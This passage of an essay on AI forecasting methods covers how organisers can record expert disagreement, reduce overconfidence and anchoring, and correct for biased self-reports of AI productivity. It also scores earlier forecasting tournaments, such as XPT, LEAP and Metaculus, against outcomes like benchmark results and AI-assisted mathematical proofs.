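Dissent can also disappear when organisers process written reasons. Karger and colleagues used a language model to extract the main reasons from participants' explanations, checked and adjusted the list by hand, and had a second model count how often each one appeared. This is practical for hundreds of explanations, but counting gives more weight to common arguments, and an unusual one may come from the only person who knows about a particular obstacle. Organisers can reduce this risk by also publishing a few reasons that only one or two people gave.

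Labels such as "experts" also hide disagreement. In the economists' study, differences between groups were small compared with those within them, so a chart of group medians would hide most of the disagreement. Some LEAP panellists drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One thought that progress since the release of ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years, while another called the previous three years "qualitatively immense". An organiser would learn more by asking each of them what rapid progress would have looked like than by giving them more data about those years.

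Readers' complaints can help organisers correct a summary. The correction to LEAP's result for rapid progress, for example, also appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post *Introducing LEAP*. Organisers would do better to show participants the summary before publication and ask whether they recognise their views in it.

### A disagreement record

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger observes that people usually argue for or against AI policies without stating the forecasts behind their positions, such as how likely they think the danger is. A disagreement record puts those forecasts in writing. It can fit on one page, with a column for each main position.

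The example below is invented. It records the views of 12 experts on whether AI systems will be as good as human researchers at month-long AI research projects by the end of 2028.

| | Position A: probably | Position B: probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | 7 people: 5 from AI companies, 2 academics | 5 people: 1 from an AI company, 4 academics |
| Main reasons | The length of task that AI can complete has grown steadily, and companies can train AI on records of their own research | Long projects give little quick feedback, and AI still chooses poor research directions |
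| Unusual reason | One person expects a new training method to remove the need for feedback | One person expects companies to use their computing power for customers instead |
| How they read the question | Humans may set the goal | Humans may set the goal, but AI must choose the methods |
| Median before discussion (range) | 65% (50% to 85%) | 15% (5% to 30%) |
| Median after discussion (range) | 60% (45% to 80%) | 20% (5% to 35%) |
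| Why they moved | They learned that recent tests used unusually tidy tasks | They heard about an AI system that had finished a ten-day project |
| Estimate if AI completes two-week projects unaided by the end of 2027 | 75% | 50% |
| Estimate if it does not | 30% | 10% |

The last two rows show a crux. The positions are 40 points apart after discussion, but they would be 25 points apart if AI completed the two-week projects and 20 if it didn't. Because the gap shrinks either way, this is a better test than one that would narrow it only if AI succeeded.

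These rows show that the two groups also disagree about the shorter projects. For Position A's figures to average 60%, its holders must think AI has about a 67% chance of completing them, while Position B's figures imply 25%. The organisers could ask both groups about these two-week projects directly, and that question would resolve a year before the main one.

To make the record more reliable, organisers should ask the people who hold each position to approve its wording, because opponents and organisers may unintentionally describe it badly. They should not force everyone into two camps. If someone gives a 40% probability and accepts arguments from both sides, her position should be recorded separately. If people changed their estimates during the discussion but can't say why, organisers should note that, because those people may simply have wanted to agree.

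Individual forecasts should be available too, so that other researchers can regroup them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the public data and code from its adversarial collaboration, lists each participant's alias, camp and conditional forecasts for every crux. In a panel of only 12, aliases alone may not keep people anonymous.

Organisers should date the record and ask the same questions again later. The Forecasting Research Institute first did this for LEAP in spring 2026, when it repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeated answers show whether positions are converging, provided that organisers compare answers from the same people. Otherwise, a change in who responds could look like a change of mind.

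Once a crux resolves, the organisers can check whether people changed their estimates as they had said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this for their own questions, which begin to resolve in 2030. If a holder of Position B still says 20% after AI has completed the two-week projects, she may have learned something else, or she may have been wrong about what would change her mind. The organisers can ask her which and add her answer to the record.

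## Biases in expert judgement about AI

A record of disagreement shows how far apart experts are, but not whether they all make the same mistake. If everyone on a panel is overconfident or starts from the same wrong figure, their answers can agree closely and still be far from the truth. Researchers in other fields have studied many of these mistakes, and organisers can reduce some of them by changing how they ask questions.

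### Overconfidence

An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than she expects. This happens partly because people build a range around the outcome they find most likely without thinking of enough ways it could be wrong, and partly because they want to be useful. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) gives the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which just misses, to one of $200,000 to $800,000, which is correct but little help to a buyer. People may also pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, software developers who estimated how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges for 50%, 75% and 90% confidence.

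In most studies, people's 90% ranges contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. Knowing the subject may not help. McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 IT professionals and 92 students about both the IT industry and the students' university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. On questions answered in percentages, the experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Experts did better than laypeople in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, but they were still overconfident. Their 75% ranges contained an average of 1.8 of the four outcomes, when they should have contained three. Laypeople's ranges contained 0.5.

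If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, and her errors follow a bell curve, she would have to make her ranges about 2.4 times as wide to reach 90%. A range that contains the truth half the time extends 0.67 standard deviations to each side of the middle, while a real 90% range extends 1.64.

Overconfidence also tends to be worse for distant forecasts. The New York Fed (2024) found that professional economic forecasters judged their own uncertainty fairly well up to a year ahead, but not beyond that. Most AI forecasts that interest policymakers extend much further. Organisers can't correct for overconfidence just by widening every range by a fixed amount. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 expert 90% ranges and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions.

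Training is the best-known remedy for overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 58% of the time. Some of them, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). This is an improvement for little effort, but they would have scored 0.250 by answering 50% to every question.

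Longer training can have lasting effects. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. But their forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points to begin with, and they could update their forecasts as news came in. In earlier studies, the benefits of training faded and carried over poorly to other subjects. An AI expert who makes forecasts about 2040 once a year gets much less practice and feedback than a tournament forecaster.

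Organisers can also reduce overconfidence by changing the question. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-number format used in the IDEA protocol, in which experts choose their own confidence level. Across three small studies of health experts and ecologists, they found that 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. Assuming a bell curve, those ranges needed to be only about 30% wider to contain the truth 80% of the time.

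Other changes to the procedure have been less successful. Interviewers often ask for the extremes before the best guess, but *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that the order made no difference to calibration. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, some participants had to consider why their first estimate might be wrong. Their 90% ranges still contained the true value only about a third of the time, similar to the other participants' ranges.

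If individual ranges stay too narrow, organisers can combine them. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, found that several ways of combining ranges reduced overconfidence. Suppose three experts give ranges of 10–20%, 15–30% and 25–50%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives 17–33%, while taking the lowest and highest values gives 10–50%. The wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but it won't help if all three experts have made the same mistake.

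Friedman also found that officials leaned towards believing whatever statement they were asked about. He asked half of them how likely a statement was to be true, such as that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and asked the rest about the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100%, but the total was 110%. Surveys about AI usually ask whether something will happen, so the same tendency could raise their estimates. An organiser can ask half the panel how likely AI is to pass a test by 2030 and the other half how likely it is to fail to. If the first group's average is 60% and the second's is 50%, which implies a 50% chance of a pass, then 55% is a reasonable compromise.

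### Anchoring

People who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it, even if it is irrelevant. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% for those who saw 65. The numbers on the wheel, called anchors, were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, or about 36% of that gap. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, or the anchor may bring to mind mostly reasons that fit it. Experts are susceptible too. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found in 1987 that estate agents who had toured a house valued it more highly if they had been given a higher asking price.

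LEAP told its experts that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours, a figure that was probably too low. Their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the source gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues adopted the midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline. Forecasters should normally start from the present value, so it was reasonable for the experts to use the figure they were given. But the error could have affected their forecasts a little or a lot, depending on how they reasoned.

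If the baseline anchored the experts as strongly as the wheel of fortune anchored its subjects, 36% of the 2.1-point correction would carry over and the median forecast would rise to about 19%. If the experts were thinking in multiples, they expected ninefold growth, and the same growth from 4.1% would give 37%. We can't tell from the published answers which is closer. The headline is also misleading, because Murphy and colleagues describe 18% as roughly four times the current level, while the experts who gave that answer had been given a baseline of 2%, which made it nine times.

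Organisers can measure how much a baseline influences forecasts by showing randomly chosen groups different plausible baselines. For example, LEAP could have shown half its panel 1.6% and the other half 6.6%. Similar forecasts from the two halves would have suggested that the baseline had little effect. To reduce the effect, organisers can ask for a first estimate before showing any figure, though experts may then stay too close to their own first answer.

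Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Asking for counterarguments has worked better. In a 2000 study by Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues, car experts were less influenced by a suggested price for a used car if they first had to say why it might be wrong. This only partly removed the effect, and a similar exercise failed to widen people's ranges, so an organiser may need different remedies for anchoring and for overly narrow ranges. When a baseline turns out to be wrong, the simplest solution is to correct it and ask the experts again.

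### Misjudging one's own work

Researchers who forecast the automation of AI research often start from how much AI helps them now. To judge this, they have to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. AI can also make work feel easier without making it faster.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested expert judgements about AI in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The table shows the predicted and measured effects, and how long a task that takes an hour without AI would take under each.

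| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 71 minutes |

After finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time. The outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although the experts had detailed information about the study and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. General optimism about AI is not an obvious explanation for these errors, since forecasters have more often underestimated its progress.

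The developers were wrong about how much AI helped overall, but their forecasts did contain useful information. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of their time, it didn't slow them down, so they had some idea of where it would help more.

The trial involved few developers, unusually large and familiar projects, and AI models that are now far out of date, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects developers today. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured is more relevant to expert elicitation, because it shows that experienced people can badly misjudge their own work.

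METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced task times by an estimated 18% for the original developers (95% interval: from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (95% interval: from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

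Holding back tasks can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six and 80% on the other four. The average saving is 38%, but if she submits only the first six, the measured saving will be 10%. Some developers also worked on other things while AI agents ran, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks. Both would make it harder for developers to avoid the tasks where AI helps most, but assigned tasks may not resemble their normal work.

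Better questions can also help. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but if she wouldn't have bothered to make the chart without AI, it may add little to her research.

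The value questions are closer to what organisers want to know but harder to answer, and METR suspected that the highest answers were overestimates. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on people's judgements of their own work. This seems sensible, though managers may also have reasons to report that an expensive tool is working.

Organisers can compare such answers with records of what people produced. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to argue that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this argument, which depends on each line of code being as useful as before. Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an unaided developer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates,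 a small but growing share of contributions made in one day would take more than 24 hours to reproduce, though this result depends on the models' judgement.

Becker and colleagues' trial shows why counting lines of code is a risky way to measure productivity. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a company that counted lines would have seen an improvement even though the tasks took longer.

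An interviewer who asks "How much faster does AI make you?" should therefore not use the answer directly in a forecast. It would be better to choose several recent tasks, ask the researcher which ones she would have done without AI, and compare her estimates with project records. Applying a standard correction to the answer is unreliable. The developers in 2025 thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's threefold speed-up by 1.5 would reduce it to twofold, but nobody knows whether people using today's tools overestimate by the same factor.

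### Employers and careers

Researchers at AI companies may be more confident than academics about automating AI research because they know about unreleased systems, because optimists join the companies, or because the two groups face different incentives. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoid the subject because they could lose funding. A professor said that people in academia seem uninformed about an idea if they don't criticise it.

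The size of the gap is uncertain. LEAP's four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, but only about a quarter of its industry group worked at leading AI companies, and many of its questions were about the use of AI rather than the automation of research. Its results could therefore miss a real gap on research automation.

Inside information could also make forecasts worse if people rely on it too heavily. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute errors in economic forecasts to such overreliance. An engineer who has watched an unreleased model solve a difficult problem may give too little weight to public evidence about how slowly companies adopt new tools.

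Organisers could look for different evidence to test each explanation.

| Possible cause of the gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of unreleased systems | Staff forecast AI results more accurately, and outsiders move towards the staff's earlier estimates once the systems become public |
| Optimists choose to work at AI companies | New employees were already more optimistic than other academics before they applied |
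| Financial interest | Staff become less optimistic after selling their shares, without having learned anything new about AI |
| A penalty for bold claims in academia | Academics expect faster progress when nobody can link them to their answers |

The most informative study would follow the same people as they change jobs. Suppose a researcher gives automated AI research by 2030 a 30% chance while at a university, 32% on accepting a company's offer, and 55% after six months there. Her estimate rose mostly after she joined, so optimism didn't lead her to the company, and the prospect of a higher salary seems to have had little effect. She may have learned something important or absorbed her new colleagues' opinions. If her short-term forecasts also became more accurate, the first explanation would be more likely.

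The four former company researchers in Field and colleagues' study had mixed views, but four is too few to settle the question, and some may have left because of their doubts. Field and colleagues published the answers anonymously and still found a gap, which is weak evidence that the gap isn't simply due to fear of public embarrassment, but participants were speaking to an interviewer who knew where they worked.

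Until better evidence exists, organisers can report the groups separately and include short-term questions to compare their accuracy. They can also ask company staff for two estimates, one using everything they know and one using only public information. A large difference would suggest that private knowledge affects their estimates, without requiring staff to reveal it. But people find it hard to ignore what they know, so the second estimate would probably still reflect some private knowledge.

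### Social pressure and wishes

Experts may also give an answer they don't quite believe. An employee might not want to contradict her company's leaders, and an academic might not want to sound naive. Participants in Field et al. generally said their colleagues held similar views. Social pressure could cause this, but so could hiring like-minded people or seeing the same evidence.

Anonymity is the usual remedy, but people in a small team may not trust it. Randomised response gives them stronger protection. Suppose an organiser asks a company's staff whether they privately think its public predictions are exaggerated. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. A "yes" reveals very little about any individual. If 65% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 points come from the half who answered honestly,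 so about 30% of the staff think the predictions are exaggerated. The method needs roughly four times as many people for the same precision, which makes it impractical for a panel of 20, and it works only if participants follow the instructions.

Experts' forecasts can also reflect what they want rather than what they expect. A researcher who says "AI won't replace scientists" may mean that it shouldn't, and a manager who gives a date for building an automated researcher may be stating a target. Someone who is worried about AI might give a high estimate of its dangers to encourage people to act.

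Political surveys provide good evidence that people sometimes give answers they don't believe. John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Many of those people apparently knew, or suspected, that the answer they would have given unpaid was wrong. Payments may do less to change AI experts' answers, especially about events decades away.

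Organisers can ask experts what they want to happen before asking what they expect, so that experts can express their preferences without putting them into the forecast. One part of Field and colleagues' interviews covered both how companies would release research-capable AI and how they should respond to it, which makes forecasts and preferences easier to confuse. If an expert expects the outcome she wants, the interviewer can ask her to imagine that it doesn't happen and to explain the most likely reason.

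## How past expert estimates have compared with events

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to score, including a set from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which months of debate changed few people's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, presumably with each date within a question counted separately. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the scores.

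### AI arrived early and green technology late

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The 2022 forecasters had thought this very unlikely to happen so soon. They had also underestimated scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probabilities each group had given to these outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

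| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but only slightly better on the Olympiad. Their forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

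Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the industry captured 0.01 million.

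In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' better results on AI are therefore weak evidence that they understood it better. They may have expected faster progress from technology in general, and AI happened to be the field that progressed quickly.

### Experts against simple rules

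Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse. Their typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

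This result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The no-change rule would have done even worse than the superforecasters on the Olympiad, because it assigns zero probability to a first gold medal. A trend line also requires a series of past measurements, which isn't available for many important questions about AI.

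One LEAP question, on driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips, offers a clear test of expert forecasts against a trend. The share was an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, explains that he expected the share to double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year, and 20% in 2030, which would require growth to slow sharply after 2027.

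So far the experts' 2027 figure looks too high. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. That is about 0.5% of the market, based on LEAP's original total of 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. Other companies' cars would add to this, but the share would still have to grow about 14-fold to reach 7.3%. Waymo alone is also behind Mayland's trend, which gives about 1% for the end of 2026. Mayland had said a regulatory backlash was one way his forecast could prove too high, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

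### Benchmarks move faster than their effects

The contrast between fast progress on benchmarks and slower adoption also appeared in an earlier tournament. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

Prieto tested for bias by finding where each true value fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. Across all questions, the results were consistent with unbiased, well-calibrated forecasts. But the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies.

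Errors in one direction had hidden errors in the other. The overestimates also tended to be large. When progress fell short of the crowd's median, it also fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more than half the time. With good calibration, only one shortfall in five would be that large.

Prieto considers the possibility that AI improves faster than people expect on tests and matters less than they expect outside them, but doubts some of the measures that suggest this. For example, the computing questions included the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the period since.

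LEAP's questions cover that later period. The table compares some of its median forecasts with what has happened.

| Question | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

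The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, and AI reached that score four years before then.

The experts also underestimated progress on the programming test, but only by about three problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The error looks as bad as the previous one because 33% was also the experts' median for the end of 2030, but a reader pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' 14% corresponds to about two. The best models at the time of the question had solved one each, and three between them.

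The time-horizon forecast shows how closely experts may follow a trend. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours, which would require the time horizon to double about every seven months. METR had reported in 2025 that the 50% time horizon had been doubling at that pace since 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos model covered most of the distance to 3.4 hours before the survey closed. Anthropic has released newer models since May, so the year-end figure will very likely exceed the experts' median.

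### A danger sign that had already appeared

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of one that kills 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

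Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

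An expert who believed these capabilities were years away would have regarded 1.5% as a figure for the 2030s, but by her own reasoning at least part of the increase already applied. Organisers who ask for forecasts that depend on a capability should therefore test current systems for it first. Otherwise, a policymaker may mistake an estimate about the present for a warning about the future.

The experts expected AI to pass the test later than it did, but that doesn't mean they also underestimated the danger, because passing a test is different from helping someone in a laboratory. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with molecular biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers the predictions that 77 superforecasters and specialists made about the results. The trial found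 that AI made no significant difference to whether the 153 novices completed a core set of tasks (Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

### The Millennium Prize question

In LEAP's 2025 forecasts, the median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, although a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%.

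In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. A day later two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

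The forecasts for 2030 may look far too low, but nobody has scored them yet. The question can't be resolved until the Clay Mathematics Institute issues a report and five mathematicians vote on whether, among other things, the solution probably needed AI.

The last condition seems easy to meet for the Riemann proof, since Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who didn't use AI. If that proof holds, a judge could argue that people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, though not by Claude's method.

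The Clay Institute's rules matter more. The institute considers a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030, gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait. He was apparently right to do so, since even a proof published on the day of Alpöge's announcement would have to wait until November 2028.

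The 2030 deadline is less of an obstacle but could still matter. The only Millennium problem solved before 2026 was officially recognized seven years after publication, and a similar delay would push recognition of this proof to 2033. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance" and said that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

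LEAP's organisers will have to decide whether a "yes" requires a formal award or only a statement from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. The median expert's Brier score will be 0.63 if the question resolves "yes" and 0.04 if it resolves "no". The lower score would be excellent, even though most readers would consider the forecast badly wrong.

The median also doesn't show how soon the experts expected a proof. Someone who thought AI would probably solve a problem by 2029 but knew the rules could reasonably have answered 20%. Mayland thought the rules might explain why others gave lower estimates than he did, though he also suspected that many hadn't seen a prediction by Google DeepMind's chief executive that a solution might be about a year and a half away.

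Other forecasts with different rules suggest that the delay isn't the whole explanation. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Their question was stricter in other ways, since it required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the result. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, remarked that one week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

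The result of a smaller case from June 2026 also depended on the question's wording. LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The question therefore remained unresolved, and readers who see only that won't know that a government had taken a very similar step.

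### How the panel's long-run estimates moved

Few of LEAP's long-run forecasts will resolve soon, but changes in the panel's answers show how its members react to events. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked them to rate on a ten-level scale how important AI would be by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity; and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The table shows the average expected level among participants who answered both times.

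| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages combine increases and decreases. About 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Experts also came to agree more on a central outcome, with the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rising from 38% to 53%.

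The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17, mainly because the superforecasters changed their estimates more. This disagreement was milder than the one about extinction in the 2022 tournament, so the two are hard to compare. Still, the smaller gap suggests that nine months of AI progress may have narrowed the disagreement more than months of argument had. The later survey ended before the year's mathematical breakthroughs, so it didn't capture the panel's reaction to them.

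Repeated surveys can show whether experts revise their forecasts too slowly. An expert who makes full use of the evidence at each step can't predict the direction of her next revision, so her revisions should roughly cancel out over time. If she instead raises her estimate in survey after survey, she probably underreacted each time. Two surveys give only one revision, so LEAP's organisers would need to repeat the question several more times to apply this test.

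### How much a few misses can show

The superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, and all four happened. If the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of this would be the product of the four probabilities:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031, or about 1 in 32,000.

For the experts' figures, it would be about 1 in 500. Either result would be strong evidence of poor calibration.

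But these outcomes, like those of most AI questions, were closely related. At the other extreme, a single cause could bring about all four, and the chance of all four would then equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figure for each group lies between the two extremes. It could be low enough to cast doubt on the superforecasters' calibration, but if the experts' figure is near 8.6%, the result would be only mildly surprising for them.

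The same problem affects the mathematical results of 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September. A forecaster who failed to predict any of them may have made a single mistake in underestimating how good AI would become at mathematics.

Separate periods provide more independent evidence. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in the Metaculus tournament, the 2022 tournament, and LEAP. Even if forecasts were unbiased and each period was equally likely to bring fast or slow progress, all three periods would be fast one time in eight. The size of the misses strengthens the case for a real bias, but three periods is a small sample.

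Another flaw in LEAP's early results is that some questions can resolve early in only one direction. Suppose organisers ask about the best scores on 20 benchmarks by 2030, and the panel is unbiased, so that ten scores will end up above its median forecasts and ten below. By late 2026, three scores may already have passed their 2030 forecasts. Nobody can yet confirm that any of the slower ones will fall short, so a progress report would list three underestimates and no overestimates. The FrontierMath and Millennium Prize results were both noticed in this way. Organisers can avoid the problem by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed.

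Related questions also make it hard to learn whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about risks by 2100, but that doesn't prove accuracy is irrelevant. If only a fifth of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-range views would appear as only about 0.13. With at most 169 participants, the institute could easily have mistaken that for chance.

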